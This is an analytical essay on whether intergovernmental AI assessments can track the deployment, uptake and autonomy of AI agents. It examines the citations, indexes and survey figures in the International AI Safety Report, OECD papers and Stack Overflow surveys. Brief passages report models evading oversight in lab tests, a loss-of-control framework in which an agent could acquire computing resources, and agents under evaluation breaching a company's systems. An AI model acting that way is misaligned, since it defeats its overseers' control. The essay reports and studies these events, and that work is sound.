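# Intergovernmental assessments as trackers of AI agent deployment

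## What are intergovernmental AI assessments, and what would tracking AI agents require?

Intergovernmental AI assessments are reports in which experts review the evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) at the request of several governments. The best known come from the International AI Safety Report team, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and, since 2026, a United Nations scientific panel. All three now write about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people instead of only answering their questions. But governments wanted these reports to inform AI policy in general, and tracking the spread of one kind of product is a narrower task.

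### AI agents, and four things to keep apart

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service, with limited human direction. If someone needs a new washing machine filter, a chatbot will reply with text, perhaps a part number and a link, while an agent can look up the part, compare prices on several shops' websites, fill in the delivery address and pay. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions Manus, a popular agent that automates web searches, software development and online purchases. Such a product combines a general-purpose AI model, like those behind chatbots, with tools, a memory and code, called scaffolding, that connects them. The model plans a step, uses a tool, takes in the result and plans again.

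Agentic AI is the broader term for systems built from one or more agents. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the term generally means several agents working together over longer periods, but many other sources use "agentic AI" and "AI agents" interchangeably.

Four facts about the shopping agent are easy to confuse. Its capability is what it can do, which here means how often it completes a purchase. Bengio and colleagues report that a pop-up advertisement can be enough to derail a whole task. Deployment means that a company has made the agent available for real use by the public, customers or its own staff. Uptake is how many people or organisations use it, and how much. Autonomy is how far it acts without human approval or supervision, which for a shopping agent largely depends on whether it stops before it pays.

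Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A company may finish a very capable agent and keep it in the laboratory for months. It may also remove the confirmation screen without changing the model, the price or the customer base, so that the agent spends money on purchases that nobody has checked.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN panel, describes a related chain in its *Preliminary Report*, running from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. According to the panel, access determines who could use AI but creates no economic value until organisations work the technology into their routines. The chain separates capability, deployment and uptake well, but it has no link for autonomy. A firm whose agents pay invoices unchecked and a firm where a clerk approves every payment would both count as adopters.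 Part of the reason may be that, as the UN panel observes elsewhere in the report, nobody has yet turned human oversight of agents into a measurable requirement.

The time horizon, a figure that both the Safety Report and the UN panel rely on, also doesn't measure autonomy. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The research organisation METR publishes the series, which it estimates by comparing how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks with how often agents succeed at them. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave time horizons of just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% for the most capable systems, doubling about every seven months. In July 2026 the UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, so the two-hour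 figure was soon out of date.

Those two hours are the time a person would need for the task. The agent may take ten minutes or run all night, so a time horizon is a poor guide to how long people leave agents alone. A longer horizon also does not mean that more agents are in use. METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information or the need to coordinate several agents. Bengio and colleagues think that 80% success probably falls short of what many professional settings would require for an agent to work alone, and they add that commercial deployment often lags behind capability. A rising time horizon is a reason to expect more autonomous products later, but it measures capability rather than deployment.

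### The three bodies

| Body | Who gave the mandate | Who writes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 2023 | An independent team of over 30 people under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Full reports, with short Key Updates in between |
| OECD | Its member governments | Staff and expert groups, among them an Expert Group on Agentic AI | Reports, the OECD.AI policy observatory, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which finds AI incidents in news reports |
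| UN panel | The UN General Assembly, in August 2025 | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Annual reports and thematic briefs |

Of these bodies, only the OECD is intergovernmental in the strict sense of being an organisation whose members are states. The Safety Report has a looser tie to governments. World leaders asked for it at Bletchley, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers, and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute help to run its secretariat. But the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues.

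The UN panel falls between the two. The General Assembly appoints its members. They come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

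The bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, so agreement between the two publications is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 2026 Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. Neither body's description of its remit lists counting deployed agents as a task.

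### Assessments and trackers

An assessment gathers and judges existing evidence for policymakers, usually without producing new data. A tracker publishes the same measure repeatedly to show change over time. The International AI Safety Report is an assessment, though its writers hope it can also do some tracking. Bengio and colleagues argue in their conclusion that regular assessment makes it possible to track change, yet earlier they call existing reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Their examples of a year's change are gold-medal results in mathematics, fuller reporting of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and new safeguards against biological misuse. Policymakers should know about these, but none is a number that readers could compare between editions. The report does give a before-and-after figure for agents (tasks of about half an hour,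 up from under ten minutes a year earlier), but this appears to rest on METR's series, which tracks capability rather than deployment.

Counts of AI users show what goes wrong when readers treat assessments as trackers. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues gives at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and in its introduction almost a billion people who use general-purpose AI in daily life. Five months later, the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. The difference of about 300 million between the two weekly figures is not reliable evidence of growth, because "leading AI systems" and "conversational AI" may cover different products, and the Safety Report's own two figures differ by nearly as much. None of the three figures is broken down by whether people chat with AI or hand tasks over to it.

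To track AI agents, a source needs a stable definition of an agent, repeated measurement, known coverage, a short reporting delay, and independence from those it measures.

Without a stable definition, a count of AI agents can rise just because existing systems are relabeled as agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard meaning for the term. It may refer to a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, or one that adapts over time. Companies that sell agents also differ in what they emphasize. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools.

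The assessments' wording creates a subtler problem for counting agents. Bengio and colleagues define an agent partly by its pursuit of goals "with little to no human oversight". On a strict reading, a shopping agent that stops for approval at every step is not an agent. If its maker then removes the approvals, the count goes up by one, even though the product already existed and only its autonomy has changed. The OECD's phrase, "a degree of autonomy", is less restrictive. A tracker needs a definition that covers the same products as their autonomy varies, or it will confuse the spread of agents with the loosening of controls on them.

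A simpler requirement is a repeated measure, which means asking the same question about the same kind of people or products on a schedule that the publisher keeps to. If a survey asks firms one year whether they use agents and the next year whether they use or plan to use them, the two results don't show a trend.

Coverage does not have to be complete, but readers must know what is missing. Some gaps are hard to close for agents. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders can see little of the AI systems that companies deploy internally. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and run it where its developer cannot observe it. The UN panel adds that economic studies of AI lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. A gap distorts a trend less if it stays constant. A tracker that misses half of all use every year may still show the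 trend correctly, but if firms shift from products on public sale to agents they build for themselves, it could show a decline while deployment grows.

The faster a quantity changes, the shorter the delay has to be. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, its current value is 2^(*t*/*d*) times a figure that is *t* months old. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the time horizon, so a year-old figure is too low by a factor of about three to eight. Deployment may well grow more slowly than capability, so this is a rough guide and probably too strict. The Safety Report's authors argued in an opinion piece, mentioned in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that the field moves far too fast for one report a year.

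Independence is the hardest test to pass because it conflicts with coverage. Usually only the company that runs an agent can log each step the agent takes and each approval a user gives. A publisher that refused company data would lose the most detailed records, but depending on that data lets companies decide what to release, in what form and for how long. The UN panel describes this situation in safety testing, where developers largely design the evaluations of their own systems and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It recommends following systems after release, partly through anonymised usage data from developers, but notes that developers have no common standard for analysing such data. Without one, usage figures from two companies may not be comparable even if both report honestly.

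### Six indicators of a change in deployment

A tracker that passed all five tests would still need the right things to measure. Six indicators would show a change in how companies deploy agents and how people use them:

- Products released, meaning the agents on offer and what each new version adds. Anyone can follow company announcements, but a launch is no evidence of users.
- The share of firms or people using agents. This is the usual survey question, and it depends heavily on what respondents take an agent to be.
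- The length of unattended runs, which is the time an agent works between one human intervention and the next. It is clock time, unlike the time horizon, and the records sit mostly with the companies.
- Default permissions: what an agent may do, as the maker ships it, before it has to stop for approval. Defaults matter because they apply to every user who never opens the settings.
- Tools that act rather than read. An agent that can only open web pages may give bad advice, whereas one that can run code, send messages or make payments can do damage directly.
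- Incidents. In the OECD's usage an AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard is one in which it plausibly could.

Product counts and user shares measure how widely agents have spread. Run lengths, default permissions and the mix of tools describe how freely agents act, which can change without affecting the figures for spread. For example, if the shopping agent's maker changed the default to let it pay for anything under £50 without asking, its unattended runs would probably get longer because it would no longer wait for a click before those purchases. A survey of firms would miss this change because it involves no new product, customer or capability.

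Incidents are harder to interpret. They may increase because agents are more common, because agents have more freedom, or because journalists have started looking for incidents. They can also involve agents that nobody has deployed. The UN panel's first thematic brief was about a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's press release, the agents responsible were being evaluated at OpenAI. The breach is serious evidence about the control of agents, but it would be a mistake to count it as a sign that more agents are in use.

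## What does the International AI Safety Report say about deployed agents, and on what sources?

The second International AI Safety Report contains little about how widely people use AI agents. In the sections that deal most with agents, Bengio and colleagues describe their spread only in general terms, writing that agents are "increasingly common across industries" and that more of them "are being deployed in the real world". They give no number of users, firms or tasks for either statement. The one chart of agents in use draws on *The AI Agent Index* (2025) by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, which lists 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, more than a year before the report came out in February 2026.

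### Mostly capability and risk

Most of the material on agents is in four sections of the Safety Report. The table sorts their main claims.

| Section | Capability | Deployment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 What is general-purpose AI? | The complexity of software tasks that agents complete doubles about every seven months | Agents are increasingly common across industries, and the infrastructure for them is expanding | Experts expect major risks as well as opportunities |
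| 1.2 Current capabilities | Agents complete some software tasks with little oversight but lose track of longer ones | AI companies put more effort into agents for software and computer use | None specific to agents |
| 2.2.1 Reliability challenges | New agents can make slide decks from web searches but cannot plan and book travel | Companies are deploying more agents, mostly for software or computer use | People have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm, and errors can spread between agents |
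| 2.2.2 Loss of control | Agents cannot yet operate alone for long, though models have evaded oversight in laboratory tests | No figures, only factors that would make a deployment riskier | Severe scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly |

Several passages in the International AI Safety Report that seem to describe agent deployment give little evidence of it. Section 1.1 describes protocols that let agents exchange messages with tools and with each other, but a protocol can exist for a long time before many people use it. Section 1.2 describes companies' efforts to build new agents, which is product development rather than deployment. Section 2.2.1 opens with a stronger claim, that AI systems have become more reliable since January 2025 and that commercial deployment has greatly increased as a result, but this covers AI systems of every kind. The claim also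 appears in a summary box without citations, and the text below doesn't discuss the supposed link between reliability and deployment.

The section on loss of control comes closest to addressing how much freedom agents have. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system could only escape human control if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. They describe the environment by its criticality (how important the systems are that the AI works with), access (the channels through which the AI can affect the world) and permissions (what the AI may do, such as run code, start a payment or open an online account). For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot could not.

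Agents' permissions would be a good basis for tracking autonomy, since someone could record them for each product. But the report's section has no data on the permissions of agents now on sale. It only warns that competition may push companies to cut back on limits to what agents can do when those limits are costly or slow to build.

One sentence in the same section may mislead readers by describing the "time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate" as doubling every seven months. It cites METR's study, which measures capability rather than autonomy.

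The International AI Safety Report uses uptake data where it exists. In its section on labour markets, it reports that AI use in the US ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and that over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI. These figures are all for AI in general. In software, one of the main fields for agents, the report describes "AI coding assistants" as widely adopted, but that term can cover anything from a tool that completes a line of code to an agent that rewrites a whole project. The lack of figures for agents is probably due more to missing sources than to lack of interest.

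The first edition of the Safety Report, from January 2025, had a wider scope that included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Casper and colleagues cite it for the risks of agents, including loss of control and users' dependence on agents. The report could not have used their index, which came out a month later.

Judging by their subjects, the two Key Updates of 2025 also lean towards capability and risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), from October, covers capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio writes in the foreword that new training methods allow AI systems to "operate autonomously for longer periods", and that this progress also makes them harder to oversee. The quoted phrase describes what systems can do, not how long people actually let them run. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), from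 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. According to its foreword, techniques for monitoring what models produce have improved, but it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

### Fourteen sources for two paragraphs

The phrase "increasingly common across industries" comes from "Updates on AI agents", a two-paragraph passage in section 1.1. The passage cites 14 distinct sources, 6 of which carry an asterisk. According to a note at the head of the reference list, the asterisk marks "industry-affiliated references", meaning papers published by a for-profit AI company or papers with more than half of their authors affiliated with one.

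| Statement in the passage | Sources | With asterisk | What the sources are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffolding let agents plan and act with less human help | 2 | 1 | Surveys of research on agents |
| Manus automates web searches, software development and purchases | 1 | 0 | A paper on Manus |
| Infrastructure for agents is expanding | 1 | 0 | A survey of communication protocols |
| Agents are increasingly common across industries | 3 | 2 | An index of products and two business surveys |
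| Developers have built agents for research, software, robots and customer service | 4 | 2 | Papers on two systems, a survey of robotics and a study of chatbots |
| Task complexity doubles about every seven months | 1 | 0 | METR's time-horizon study |
| Agents will bring major opportunities and risks | 2 | 1 | Papers on harms and ethics |
| Total | 14 | 6 | |

Only the index by Casper and colleagues, which has no asterisk, and the two business surveys are relevant to how far agents have spread. The index counts products and sorts them by specialty, such as software engineering, computer use or scientific research, not by industry. It doesn't record, for example, whether a bank or a hospital uses a coding agent.

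One of the starred sources is *The State of AI in 2025*, by the consultancy McKinsey. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Casper's index, summarises what is evidently the same survey. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This measures uptake only loosely, because "at least experimenting" groups a firm running a two-week trial with a firm whose agents handle every invoice. A single survey also can't show an increase. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are "prone to conflicts of interest and hype", but accept that interest in agents has clearly grown.

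The other starred source is *Enterprise AI Development: Obstacles & Opportunities* (2025), which the polling company Morning Consult produced with IBM. It covers how companies build AI, a step before deployment. IBM has a commercial interest in the findings because its watsonx platform is one of the 30 agents in the 2025 index.

These sources make the sentence plausible, and it is probably true, but it is broader than the evidence. The index records when agents were released but not who uses them, and McKinsey's figure on users comes from a single summer.

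The statement about customer service has a weaker basis. The report's source for it is a 2021 study, *AI-Based Chatbots in Customer Service and Their Effects on User Compliance*, which predates ChatGPT. The same passage cites Casper and colleagues, who note that many supposedly agentic systems for customer service exist, but that these did not meet their criteria. The passage therefore combines sources that disagree about what an agent is, and a reader would have to look up both to notice.

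The report's asterisks are useful, and few policy reports offer anything like them, but they are based on who wrote a source and reveal little about where its information came from. An asterisk doesn't make a source wrong. All nine references behind the report's list of example agents have one because the makers of a product usually write its documentation. Casper's index has no asterisk because its authors work at universities, but they filled it largely with information that developers had chosen to publish. McKinsey's survey has an asterisk, although the answers came from other companies. A reader who ignored every starred source in the passage would lose the only figure on firms that use agents and keep an index that depends on developers' disclosures.

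### How Casper and colleagues counted agents

Between August 2024 and January 2025, Casper and colleagues looked for agents through web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists. To count as an agent, a system had to reach goals without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if pursuing an objective, and plan over many steps. They left out plain language models, most frameworks for building agents, and systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could search the web.

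Each system that qualified got a single entry, even if it had several versions, and an "agent card" with 33 fields covering topics from the underlying model to safety testing. The team filled in the cards from public information and sent drafts to the developers for correction, but only 36% of the developers replied.

About half of the 67 systems first became available in the second half of 2024. Fifty specialised in software engineering or computer use, and 45 came from developers in the United States. Companies made 49, and academic groups made the other 18.

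Bengio and colleagues reproduce the release timeline and the breakdown by domain. Their caption refers to 67 "deployed" agents and to the domains in which agents "are being used", and both phrases go further than the index does. In the last step of selection, Casper's team could admit systems at their own discretion, and they used this to include products that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner. The domains describe what each system specialises in. If a single research agent had more users than the other 66 systems combined, most agent use would be research, but the chart would still show software and computer use far ahead.

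The dates are a bigger problem. The chart supports a paragraph on what has happened "since the publication of the last Report (January 2025)", but the index ends on the last day of 2024, so it covers none of that period. It omits every agent released in 2025, including OpenAI's Operator. The report mentions another of the omitted agents, ChatGPT Agent, in its next sentence.

The timeline may also exaggerate growth. The index excludes systems that were obsolete by the end of 2024, so early agents are more likely to be missing than recent ones. Suppose developers released 16 agents every half-year from the start of 2023, and half of the remaining agents became obsolete every six months. A snapshot at the end of 2024 would contain 16 agents from the latest half-year, 8 from the one before, then 4 and 2. Of those 30 agents, 16 would date from the second half of 2024, even though the pace of releases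 never changed.

More generally, if releases are constant and a share *s* of agents survives each half-year, the latest of the four half-years makes up 1/(1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³) of the list. That is 25% if no agents disappear, 34% if 80% survive and 53% if half do. The latest half-year actually made up about half of the list, so releases did speed up unless agents became obsolete very fast, but the timeline overstates the increase.

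### What a count of products can show

A list of products is good evidence that a type of agent exists, of who develops it, and of how open those developers are about it. Casper and colleagues found that the developers of 47 systems had released documentation, while only 13 systems had a public safety policy and 6 had public results from external safety evaluations. A survey of users could not have produced these findings.

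The list provides much less information about uptake. Each agent card had a field for usage statistics, but the published findings contain no totals for users or tasks. By its own account, the list covers only systems with descriptions in English and probably under-represents those that organisations use internally.

The count of 67 also doesn't reflect changes in autonomy. Different releases of a system share one entry, so the count stays the same when an update loosens an agent's permissions.

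The successor index shows how such a count can mislead. It lists 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, fewer than half as many as the year before. The number fell because Staufer and colleagues, starting from 95 candidates, chose to cover fewer systems in more depth, not because agents had become rarer. An agent now had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things in its environment. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Agents that could only write code no longer qualified. IBM's watsonx, which the 2024 index had rejected as insufficiently agentic, was now included, and comparing the totals can't show whether the product or the test had changed.

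Unlike the older index, this newer one records agents' autonomy. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants mostly fall between L1 and L3, and browser agents between L4 and L5. On business platforms, people design an agent step by step at L1 or L2, but once it is running, an incoming email may set it off at L3 to L5 with nobody involved.

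Similar products can also differ greatly in how independently they act. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval at checkout, while Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, runs on its own once started. Any list would still count each as one product.

The team took these levels from documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave. Only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The index also has no data on how many people use an agent at each level or how many change the default settings. It is still closer to a measure of autonomy than anything in the Safety Report's four sections on agents. The index came out in the same month as the Safety Report, too late to be included, because the report drew on evidence from before December 2025.

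### The gaps that the writers admit

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges many of the weaknesses in its evidence. It states that developers share limited and inconsistent information about agents, citing Casper's index, which it also uses as evidence that agents are spreading. It describes the same problem with information about internal deployment. The report accepts that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that this makes independent study harder.

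The International AI Safety Report says that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack standardisation. If one company tests its agent on short purchases and another on whole software projects, a buyer can't use their success rates to decide which agent needs less supervision. The report mentions several attempts to improve evaluation, including new tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of how easily attackers can hijack an agent. Such tests would give better information about what agents can do and how they fail, but not about how many are in use.

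Bengio and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence of failures between interacting agents in deployed systems, and they count their own review among the "static snapshots" of AI capabilities.

None of the four sections' lists of evidence gaps includes the lack of data on how many people use agents or how much they let agents do unsupervised. The closest the report comes is a remark in a later section, on societal resilience, that several AI companies have begun to release usage data and that research gaps remain. I think this omission matters more than any single weak citation, because a research funder would look to the evidence gaps for ideas.

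### Is synthesis the right method?

The Safety Report bases its judgements on a synthesis of existing studies, and over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. External specialists reviewed early drafts. An advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then commented on a consolidated version.

Setting studies side by side works well when they conflict. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that programmers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistants, alongside one in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. They also cite research in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it. Reading only the favourable or only the unfavourable studies could lead a minister to expect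 too much from coding agents or to dismiss them. Few governments have the staff to find and compare all of this work themselves.

The method also has drawbacks. A synthesis without data of its own can't supply a number that nobody has collected, and it inherits the definitions, dates and gaps of its sources. It can also introduce new errors when it summarizes them. For example, the report says that recent agents, including Claude 4 and ChatGPT Agent, cannot yet plan and book travel. Both are from 2025, but the source for the claim is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind paper from 2024, which can't be evidence of what those products were unable to do. The claim may well have been correct, and the report cites other studies to show that failure rates rise with the length of a task.

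Expert review is not very good at catching a citation that is a year too old for its sentence. The Safety Report has more than 1,400 references, and reviewers are far more likely to notice a bad argument. Casper belongs to the report's writing group, so the team had access to someone who knew exactly what the index had counted. The caption is more likely to be loose because it was shortened than because the team misunderstood the index.

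The drawbacks of synthesis matter more for deployed agents than for other topics in the International AI Safety Report. Comparing studies is most valuable when many of them address the same question, as they do on programmers' productivity. On the spread of agents, the report drew on an index of products and two business surveys, which all measured different things and so could not be combined into a rate of uptake.

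Some of the problems would be easy to fix. The caption could describe the domains as those that agents specialise in, and the text could state that the data end before the period under discussion. The lack of usage data is harder to fix, but the series has gone beyond existing studies before. For the 2026 edition, it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on new forecasts of AI capabilities and with the OECD on scenarios for 2030. It could commission a yearly survey of agent use in the same way.

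## What does the OECD measure about the uptake of agents?

The OECD already surveys firms and workers about AI, so it is better placed than the Safety Report's team to find out how many people use agents. So far it has published few such figures. Those in its main paper on the subject come from outside sources, chiefly a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. The OECD's own surveys and web data cover a much wider range of people, but nearly all the published results are about AI in general or chatbots.

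### How the OECD defined an agent

The main paper is the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published on 13 February 2026. It is mostly about terminology, and only about three of its 34 pages deal with uptake. According to a detailed summary in PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the paper reviews definitions from 18 sources and compares them with the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

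The team broke the definition into elements and noted which ones the sources used when they defined agents. All 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs (an agent's outputs are usually actions), and most mentioned autonomy. Many, but not all, mentioned influence on the environment and adaptiveness. Sources often only implied inference, and just four mentioned data or input.

An advantage of treating agents as a kind of AI system is that rules and statistics for AI systems also cover them. But the two features common to every source, objectives and outputs, can't distinguish an agent from a chatbot because every AI system has them. Agents differ from chatbots mainly in their autonomy and influence on the environment, which are matters of degree, so anyone who wants to count agents still has to decide how much autonomy makes a system an agent.

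The paper draws a clearer line between a single AI agent and agentic AI, in which several coordinated agents usually divide a task and delegate its parts. Inria (2026), the French research institute for computer science, likewise found multi-agent collaboration in all the definitions of agentic AI it compared. In August 2026, the French data protection authority, CNIL, noted in *Agentic AI* (2026) that the OECD's paper contained around ten proposed definitions, and concluded that none was universally accepted.

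The most useful part of the paper for tracking is probably its scale of "action autonomy", which has four levels. Applied to the shopping agent from earlier, they would look like this:

- No action: the agent recommends a filter, and the user decides whether to buy it.
- Low: the agent fills the basket but pays only if the user approves.
- Medium: the agent pays unless the user steps in to stop it.
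- High: the agent pays without any human involvement.

A product's default settings would be enough to place it on this scale, and changing them would move it up or down. The paper's uptake figures do not use the scale, though, because the survey behind most of them did not cover how much respondents let their agents do.

### One coding tool, four totals

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how much the definition matters. It can complete a line as the programmer types, or edit files and run tests by itself. Suppose 100 developers use it. Forty only accept completed lines, 30 let it edit files and run tests but approve every command, 25 let it work without approvals, and 5 have several Copilot agents working together unsupervised on one project.

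| What counts | Which developers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of a product that has agent features | All of them | 100 |
| An AI agent in the OECD's sense | Those who let Copilot act with some autonomy | 60 |
| An agent that needs "minimal to no direct human intervention" | Those who do not approve each command | 30 |
| Agentic AI in the OECD's sense | Those who coordinate several agents | 5 |

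The third row uses the wording of Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). If ten of the developers who approve every command stopped doing so, the total in that row would rise from 30 to 40, while the count of AI agents under the OECD's definition would stay at 60. Either count could be useful, but the OECD's paper sets out one definition and takes its main uptake figure from a survey that used the other.

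The survey itself also didn't separate copilots from agents consistently. It counted developers who used AI "exclusively in copilot/autocomplete mode" as not using agents. Yet when Stack Overflow asked people who used or developed agents which "agents, copilots or assistants" they had used, 82% named ChatGPT and 68% named GitHub Copilot, the top two answers. According to PPC Land, the OECD's paper presents these tools as the leaders in "out-of-the-box agent usage", although many of the respondents may only have chatted with ChatGPT.

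### Where the uptake figures come from

The uptake figures that PPC Land reports from the paper all come from Stack Overflow's mid-2025 survey, except for one count of software projects by SuperAGI, a company that makes agent software. More than 49,000 people in 177 countries took part in the survey, but many skipped questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Figure | Source | Sample | Question or measure |
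|---|---|---|---|
| About half use agents or plan to, and 38% have no plans to | Stack Overflow | 31,877 | Are you using AI agents in your work? |
| 81% have concerns about security and privacy, and 87% about accuracy | Stack Overflow | 28,930 | Agreement with statements about agents |
| Software engineering is the most common use, at 84% | Stack Overflow | 12,301 | What are you using agents for? |
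| 64% of data scientists, engineers and analysts use agents mainly for data and analytics | Stack Overflow | A subgroup of the survey | What are you using agents for? |
| ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot are the most popular ready-made tools | Stack Overflow | 8,323 | Which of these have you used? |
| Ollama and LangChain are the most popular tools for coordinating or building agents | Stack Overflow | 3,758 | Which of these have you used in the past year? |
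| Projects using agent frameworks rose by 920% from early 2023 to mid-2025 | SuperAGI | Projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code | Number of projects using frameworks such as AutoGPT and CrewAI |

The figure of "nearly half" combines respondents who used agents with those who only planned to. In Stack Overflow's results, 30.9% of respondents used agents at work: 14.1% daily, 9% weekly and 7.8% monthly or less often. Another 17.4% did not use agents but planned to. A further 13.8% used AI only in copilot or autocomplete mode, and 37.9% had no plans to use agents. Counting those who planned to use agents raises the figure to 48.3%, which overstates uptake by more than half.

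The OECD's summary of the results on AI agents accurately says that nearly half of respondents "use them or plan to do so". The paper's chart title, "Half of developers on Stack Overflow plan to use AI agents", is less precise and is wrong if taken literally, because that half includes developers who already use agents. Stack Overflow drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same answers, writing that agents were "not yet mainstream" because 52% of respondents either did not use them or kept to simpler tools.

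At least 65% of the people in another chart were not known users of agents, although its title describes those with concerns as "developers using AI agents". The chart covers 28,930 people who responded to the statements about concerns, and only about 9,850 people had said that they used agents. The concerns of the rest may help to explain why they stay away from agents, but they are weak evidence of what people who have tried agents experience. Even the question on what people use agents for drew about 2,450 more answers than there were declared users. Some of the additional respondents may have skipped the earlier question on whether they used agents, and others may have been unsure whether their tools counted.

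About 78% of the survey respondents who answered the question on agents were professional developers, and another 8% were learning to code. Respondents chose to take part, and most of them probably came to the survey because they already used Stack Overflow. Programmers are among the people most likely to use agents, because much of the work on developing agents goes into coding tools. The share of respondents who use agents is therefore a poor guide to use among nurses, shop managers or office workers. It also can't be converted into a share of firms, because one firm may employ thousands of respondents and another none.

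SuperAGI's figure of 920% means that the number of projects grew to slightly more than ten times its starting level, which was close to zero because AutoGPT appeared only in spring 2023 and CrewAI later still. The frameworks in the count are also not the most widely used. In Stack Overflow's survey, 7.5% of those who answered the question on frameworks had used CrewAI, against 33% for LangChain. Among ready-made tools, AutoGPT reached 4.7%, and OpenHands, the new name for another framework in SuperAGI's count, reached 1%. A project on GitHub may be a company's main product or a student's weekend experiment, so the figure shows that developers were interested in building agents, not how many agents anyone deployed.

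These sources contain too little data to support the OECD's heading "Uptake is accelerating". Stack Overflow's survey covers one point in time. The GitHub count compares two dates, which is enough to show growth, but showing acceleration requires at least three.

### A second survey, with changed answers

In late April 2026, Stack Overflow ran a newer survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals. *Agents on a leash* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 59% would be about three percentage points, far too small to explain the rise.

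But the samples may differ in other ways. The second survey was much smaller, and people who like agents may have been more willing to answer a short survey about them. A different mix of jobs is less likely to explain the whole increase. Stack Overflow gives figures for five job groups, and daily use in all of them was well above the previous year's overall 14%, ranging from 28% among academic researchers to 52% among software architects.

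Stack Overflow also changed the answers that respondents could choose. In 2025, people who did not use agents could say that they planned to, that they used AI only in copilot mode, or that they had no plans to use agents. In 2026, the last two options were replaced by one for people who used other, non-autonomous AI tools and one for people who used no other AI tools. The share who planned to use agents fell from 17% to 4%, perhaps because many of them had started, though some may have chosen one of the new options instead. Stack Overflow's comparison chart seems to count the 2025 respondents who had no plans as users of other AI tools, which is not what they had answered. The answers for daily, weekly and less frequent use stayed the same, so the rise in use is more reliable than any change among non-users.

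The combined share for "use or plan to use" rose 15 points, from 48% to 63%, while actual use rose 28 points. A headline figure that includes plans therefore understates growth in use when people act on their plans, and would overstate it if many people made plans and dropped them.

The newer survey also comes closer to measuring autonomy. In Stack Overflow's results, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from changing a system without approval. Read literally, the 2025 definition would exclude many of these people because their agents need regular human intervention, yet most respondents say they use agents. If Stack Overflow asked the autopilot question in the same words every year, it would have a small time series on how much autonomy developers give agents.

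The OECD's distinction makes a large difference here too. In their current work, 16% of respondents described overlapping or coordinated agents, while 69% used a single agent. If the 16% refers to people who use agents, about 9% of the whole sample had agentic AI in the OECD's sense. Reported uptake could therefore be 59% or 9%, depending on the definition used.

### What the OECD's own surveys cover

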